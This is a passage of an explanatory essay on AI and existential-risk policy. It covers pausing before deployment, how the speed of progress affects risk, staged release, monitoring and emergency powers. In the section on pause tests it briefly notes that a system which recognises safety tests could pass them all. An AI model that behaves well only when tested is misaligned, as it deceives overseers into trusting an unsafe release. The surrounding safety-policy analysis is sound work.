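
Researchers probably make the most safety progress per year once they can study the finished system directly. Before then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Bostrom therefore favours developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

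In one scenario from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and then 2%. An initial risk of 20% would drop to about 10% in the first 16 months, but only to about 8% after five more years. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and less than four months if it is 5%. At 1%, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and nobody knows whether safety research would speed up so much.

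A pause of this kind works like burn-in. It cannot stop people from misusing a defect-free system after its release, and developers have to repeat it for each new generation of systems.

People can also use tests during the pause to decide when to end it. In Bostrom's model, a system with launch risk x fails each test with probability x. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and it passes three tests. The probability that its risk is 10% rises to 85%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, three passes raise that probability only to 59%. Such tests can identify a very risky system but are poor at measuring a moderate risk, and a system that recognises them could pass them all. Even so, launching after good results and continuing to work after bad ones does better than a date fixed in advance in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. The average wait gets longer in some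 scenarios and shorter in others.

A company ahead of its rivals could pause on its own until they catch up. Bostrom prefers this to a government ban because it ends by itself and needs no enforcement. But he puts any current lead at a few months, too short for the 16-month pause in the example, so a pause that long would require rivals to agree to stop together. Longer or broader pauses can backfire. Work may move to less careful developers or secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early may also make people unwilling to accept a later one that would do more good.

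### When faster progress lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome faster technological progress, even if it is more dangerous for a while. They start with state risk, where the yearly hazard depends on the level of technology the world has reached. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

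H = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at every dangerous level. If the world would have spent 40 years at levels that carry a hazard of 1% a year, doubling the speed raises its chance of getting through from 67% to 82%.

Acceleration improves the chance of long-term survival only if the hazard eventually falls enough to keep the total risk finite. In that case, any acceleration along the same path reduces the total. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, a ten-year leap raises the chance of never suffering a human-caused catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. If the total risk is infinite, the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without a temporary acceleration. Acceleration could still bring the catastrophe closer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in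 which faster growth shortens civilisation's life expectancy.

Safety measures must speed up along with everything else. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 15 and protection against it in year 20. If the hazard is 1% a year in between, the total risk is about 5%. If faster progress brings the technology forward to year 5 but protection still takes until year 20, the total risk rises to 14%. Faster AI development could have this effect if safety research depends on slow work by people, or if laws take as long to pass as they do now.

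Transition risk is harder to judge because it comes from the act of developing technology. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power z. The time spent on each step is inversely proportional to speed, so the risk per step is proportional to

speed^(z − 1)

If z = 1, speed doesn't change the risk of each step, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. Doubling the speed doubles that risk if z = 2 and lowers it by 29% if z = 0.5. For advanced AI, hurried testing and a race between developers would both raise z above 1.

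Good policy can help, since faster progress gives people more reason to spend on safety during the risky steps. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk for any z below 5. A limit this high depends on a planner who responds well to danger and on protections that cover many experiments at no extra cost. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases provides that kind of protection, but safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself does not.

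Trammell and Aschenbrenner support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow progress in general, and they do not conclude that dangerous technology should be left unregulated. They also point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all of biology. The equivalent for AI would be to speed up work on testing, monitoring and defence, which lowers the risk whether or not the rest of AI development slows down.

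### What to build first

Different measures are useful at different times, so the expected shape of the hazard affects how people should divide their money and attention.

| Measure | If the danger peaks early | If the danger persists |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Removes defects when the hazard is highest | Helps only if developers repeat it for every model |
| Staged release | Limits the harm while engineers find faults | Helps with new models, but not against misuse of old ones |
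| Emergency capacity | Most likely to be needed in the first years | Needs money and practice for generations |
| Lasting institutions | May take shape after the peak has passed | Lower the hazard in every later year |
| Monitoring | Gives warning during the peak | Also reveals whether safeguards are decaying |
| Saved resources | Come too late if nobody spends them at the peak | Pay for protection against dangers that nobody can foresee yet |

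Suppose a model will carry out 100 million tasks a day, and a hidden defect causes a serious failure once in ten million. After a full release, the defect causes ten failures a day. In a staged release that starts with 1% of the work, it causes one every ten days, with a 95% chance of at least one within a month. If engineers repair the defect after that month, it will have caused about three failures instead of 300. Emergency capacity means having people ready to withdraw a model, cut off its access to other systems and keep essential services running without it. It can stop a small failure from growing, but it cannot help after an existential catastrophe.

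If the risk is constant, an institution that lowers it permanently is worth much more than one that lowers it for a single century. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut would lower the risk to 18% and raise the value of the future from 4 centuries to about 4.56. That gain of five-ninths of a century is more than five times the gain from the same cut lasting only one century. Thorstad thinks people might found institutions that last for several centuries, which would be long enough to cover the next 200 years, but doubts that any would still be working after millions of years.

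A persistent hazard also gives people a reason to save some of the money meant for safety, because money that earns 3% a year after inflation grows about eightfold in 70 years. Saving it only makes sense if civilisation survives those 70 years and whoever controls the money still spends it on safety.

### Hedging with even odds

People who do not know which pattern they face can divide their effort. Suppose the cumulative hazard over the next 200 years is 0.5 in either case, giving a 61% chance of survival. If the hazard is front-loaded, all of it falls in the first 20 years. If it is persistent, the hazard is 0.25% every year. People can run two programmes, each of which halves the hazard in either the first 20 years or the following 180. Two programmes aimed at the same period cut its hazard to a quarter.

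| Choice | Survival if front-loaded | Survival if persistent | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programmes early | 88% | 63% | 76% |
| One early, one later | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Both programmes later | 61% | 85% | 73% |

Splitting the effort does best because the second programme in any period removes less hazard than the first. It remains best as long as the probability of a front-loaded hazard is between about 29% and 59%. In the cyberattack example, a win for defenders might raise that probability from 50% to 60%, and a loss might lower it to 20%. Either result would justify putting all the effort into one period here, though a win would only barely do so.

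If people split their effort between an early programme and a later one, they have to start the early one now but can delay part of the later one and learn more before designing it. The rest of the later programme can't wait, because institutions take time to build and may be harder to create once powerful groups depend on unregulated AI.

Measures that work in both periods remove the need to choose between them. In this example, two programmes that each cut the hazard by 30% throughout the 200 years do as well as the split, even though a specialised programme halves the hazard in its own period. Several realistic measures work in both periods. Compulsory incident reports with fixed definitions and usage figures for each system help engineers find early faults and would later show whether the hazard was falling. Outside testers with permanent funding can examine the first advanced system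 and the fiftieth. Better detection of new diseases protects people whether an attacker uses this year's AI or a model from 2080. Hospitals and power companies that train staff to work without AI can switch off a faulty system during a crisis, and the training also slows the loss of skills that would weaken oversight over time.

A government might need emergency powers to halt training runs or seize computing equipment during a dangerous transition, but if it kept them indefinitely, it could become a permanent tyranny. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by giving these powers an expiry date and requiring a new vote to renew them, while keeping the duty to report incidents permanent.
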